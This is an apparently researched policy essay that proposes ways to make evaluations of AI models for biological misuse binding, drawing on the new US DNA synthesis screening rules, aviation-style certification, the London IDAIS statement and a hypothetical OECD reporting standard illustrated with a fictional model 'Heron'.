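On 5 November the White House replaced the framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the new terms, which take full effect in October 2027. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and test the screening by trying to defeat it. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and remain ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

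This is close to what a binding standard for model evaluations would need. A public body defines the test, checks the tools instead of trusting companies' assurances, and attaches a penalty that people will notice. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

The policy has gaps that a standard for AI would probably share. It applies only within the United States and covers only buyers with federal funding. NTI points out that suppliers with purely private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers new benchtop synthesis machines but not the many already in laboratories. In the same article, Endy worried that NIST had to do a lot in a short time without assured funding.

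*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to the American market could spread screening abroad through economic incentives, without multilateral diplomacy. Hopkins recommends using federal purchasing and aligning the American rules with ISO standards, and notes parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. If each jurisdiction cited the same ISO text, a supplier could meet most of its obligations with one system.

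Screening is easier to standardise than model evaluation. NIST has built a set of test sequences and sent blinded copies to the makers of screening tools to see whether they agree on a minimum. Experts can usually say whether a tool should have flagged a particular sequence, but they can't yet say how much of Heron's help to a novice should count as dangerous. The precedent therefore supports a common way of testing and reporting more than a common pass mark.

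### A certifying international body

Governments could also set up an organisation to certify that countries or companies meet a standard. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes one that would certify countries, checking whether their rules met the international standard and whether they enforced them. Members would then refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries.

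Civil aviation standards are enforced partly by restricting market access. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards and audits national aviation authorities. The United States also assesses foreign authorities against those standards, and if one falls short, that country's airlines can't start new services to the United States. The country suffers commercially even though ICAO has imposed no fine.

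Certifying countries would have an advantage in biology because the international inspectors would not need to see Heron's most dangerous answers. They would study Institute A's methods, staff and legal powers instead. They could also ask Institute A to run a harmless practice test and compare its results with those of other institutes.

Support for an international body is growing, though not specifically for biology. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for a body to oversee how developers contain models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* also reports that the EU technology chief said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient for rogue AI systems.

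Such a body would need money, expert staff and governments willing to act on a bad report. Chan and colleagues note that international committees on biotechnology misuse have struggled with inadequate funding and weak enforcement. Few governments seem likely to refuse American software because an inspector rated the United States poorly.

### What the London statement asks for

Scientists from China and the West considered these questions at the fifth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the series in 2023. The consensus statement appears in full in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from 清华大学智能产业研究院, the AI institute that Zhang founded at Tsinghua University.

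The signatories want the leading AI jurisdictions to be able to test for themselves whether models give "meaningful uplift" to biological misuse, both by experts and by non-experts. They call for tiers of oversight like the biosafety levels of laboratories, where precautions increase with the hazard. Authorities would get early access to any model that might give dangerous help, "so consequential judgements are not left to developers alone". The signatories also want governments to coordinate on comprehensive, mandatory DNA synthesis screening as an immediate priority.

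The signatories asked governments and developers to set capability thresholds for cyberattacks together and put them in a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary commitments. A model that reached a threshold would be tested before release and delayed if necessary. They did not extend the compact to biology, where they expect the danger to develop more slowly.

The statement is not binding, and its signatories do not define the tiers. If the United States and China each built their own testing capacity and set their own tiers, Heron could fall in the top tier in one country and a lower one in the other. Still, prominent Chinese and Western scientists have agreed that public authorities should examine such models early, and an agreement on common tests would depend on that premise.

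### A reporting standard from draft to penalty

A common reporting standard is the easiest kind to make binding, because governments don't have to agree on how dangerous a result is. The OECD would be a reasonable host because it already runs the chemical data system and the G7 reporting questionnaire, and it can adopt decisions that legally bind its members. A member that abstains is not bound but doesn't block the others, so the United States could abstain at first. The route below is hypothetical, but each step is based on an existing arrangement.

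Drafting could start with the NTI and Concordia AI working group. Its planned template and the STREAM criteria would supply most of the reporting fields. Specialists from the government institutes would then divide the text into a short core of definitions and duties, and an annex of reporting fields and test settings.

The OECD's members would adopt the core of the standard as a binding decision that gives each government two duties. Each government would have to require a report in the common form before its agencies bought a leading model or its regulator accepted the developer's evaluation. It would also have to accept a report that any participating institute had checked. Non-members could join, as they have for the OECD's rules on chemicals, and China could use the same form at home without joining.

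A committee of the institutes would update the annex, and each change would bind every government that did not object in time. Suppose the committee finds that reports often omit the model's reasoning-effort setting, and on 1 February it proposes a new field for it. Governments have 60 days to object. If none has done so by 2 April, the field becomes compulsory 90 days later, on 1 July. A government that objected would not be bound by the change, but would have to publish its reasons.

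Heron's developer then files two versions of its report. The public version contains the scores, comparison groups and settings. The full version, with the questions and Heron's answers, goes only to a small vetted team at Institute A, in the developer's home country. The team checks it, reruns a sample and signs a statement that the public version is accurate. Institute B receives the statement and the settings but not the dangerous answers. If Institute B doubts the result, it can ask Institute A to repeat part of the test under different conditions. The developer agrees to this exchange when it files, so that secrecy laws don't prevent the institutes from talking.

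If the report leaves out Heron's score with the search tool, Institute A gives the developer 30 days to add it. If the developer refuses, the participating governments stop accepting the report, their agencies can't buy Heron, and regulators with the power to fine the company can do so. A deliberate lie would be more serious. The American synthesis policy relies on the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, and a purchasing condition for AI could rely on it too.

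A complete and honest report that Heron is dangerous would satisfy the standard. Separate rules about safeguards would determine the response. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that governments should agree on responses in advance and pair each warning sign with a specific action. One of his signs is evidence that someone without advanced training used AI to overcome experimental problems that once required expert judgement. He pairs it with independent testing of models before deployment. He criticises the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 because it mostly lets companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

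The main weakness of this route is that Institute A might be lenient with an important national company. Regular comparisons on harmless questions would reveal poor technique but not necessarily favouritism. Letting a second institute inspect a small random sample of the confidential reports would help, if the home government permitted it.

### Obstacles and replies

#### Hazardous information in the tests

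A binding standard normally has to be public, but the most sensitive biological tests can't be. Standard-setters can publish the method and leave the test material with a trusted body. The new US screening policy does something similar by making NIST responsible for the list of worrying sequences and for testing the screening tools. This arrangement solves the problem almost completely for a reporting standard. It works less well for a standard that requires identical tests everywhere, because many more people would have to hold the questions.

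#### Trade and state secrets

Developers fear losing valuable models, and governments fear revealing what they know about weapons. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention accept "managed access", in which a site may cover sensitive equipment if it shows its compliance another way. Similarly, a developer could let testers query Heron on its own computers without giving them a copy, which should satisfy most companies. State secrets are harder to protect this way, and governments will probably share the most sensitive tests with only one or two close allies.

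#### Rapid change in the models

*Double-Edged DNA*, an older article on gene synthesis in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that voluntary guidelines would be better than regulations, which are slow to write and hard to modify. The technology has moved quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a count in which almost as many AI-enabled biological tools appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. But the voluntary American guidance on synthetic DNA went thirteen years without a full replacement, so being voluntary didn't keep it up to date.

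A fixed timetable matters more than whether the text is binding. Even the new policy requires a review only every four years, which would be far too slow for AI models. A timetable can also go wrong, as it did with the October 2026 deadline, when suppliers faced a new duty without the promised guidance. A standard for evaluations could avoid this by keeping the old version in force until guidance for the new one is ready.

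#### Openly released weights

A penalty can't bring back published weights, so a rule has to apply before release. Özcan and colleagues propose sharing capable models under the right conditions and restricting access when there is a credible threat of misuse. The London signatories recommend removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open models, though they don't consider this a lasting solution. In a case Chan and colleagues describe, a model's makers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, and other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability.

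Restricting data is another option. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports on a RAND study that recommends nine measures. The study's lead author, Steph Guerra, would give legitimate scientists tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse. This would slow research, because biologists are used to sharing data freely. An open model from a country outside the agreement would still be available to everyone, so Pacific Forum published an argument that the United States and China both have an interest in cooperating on open-source biological risk. None of the legal mechanisms fully solves this problem unless the main producers of open models take part.

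#### States opposed to binding rules

The United States rejects global governance of AI, and other governments may refuse limits on a technology they hope to profit from. But the new US screening policy shows that the United States will impose verified biological standards, with penalties, when it controls them. A common text that each country enforces through its own laws and budget is therefore more realistic than an international regulator.

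There is also some support from people whom governments listen to. Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws to prevent the use of AI to create biological weapons. American and Chinese experts who met in Beijing in November 2025 later issued the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* of NTI and the Chinese arms control association CACDA. They want experts to develop standards together for overseeing research that could be misused, as a reference for governments, which could use it without conceding any sovereignty.

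Support from experts and executives does not guarantee a law, even within one country. Major American DNA suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market, and members of both parties have sponsored bills in both chambers of Congress. But Panjabi wrote in October that the Senate bill had not advanced since January, and in November NTI was still asking Congress to combine the two bills and pass them.
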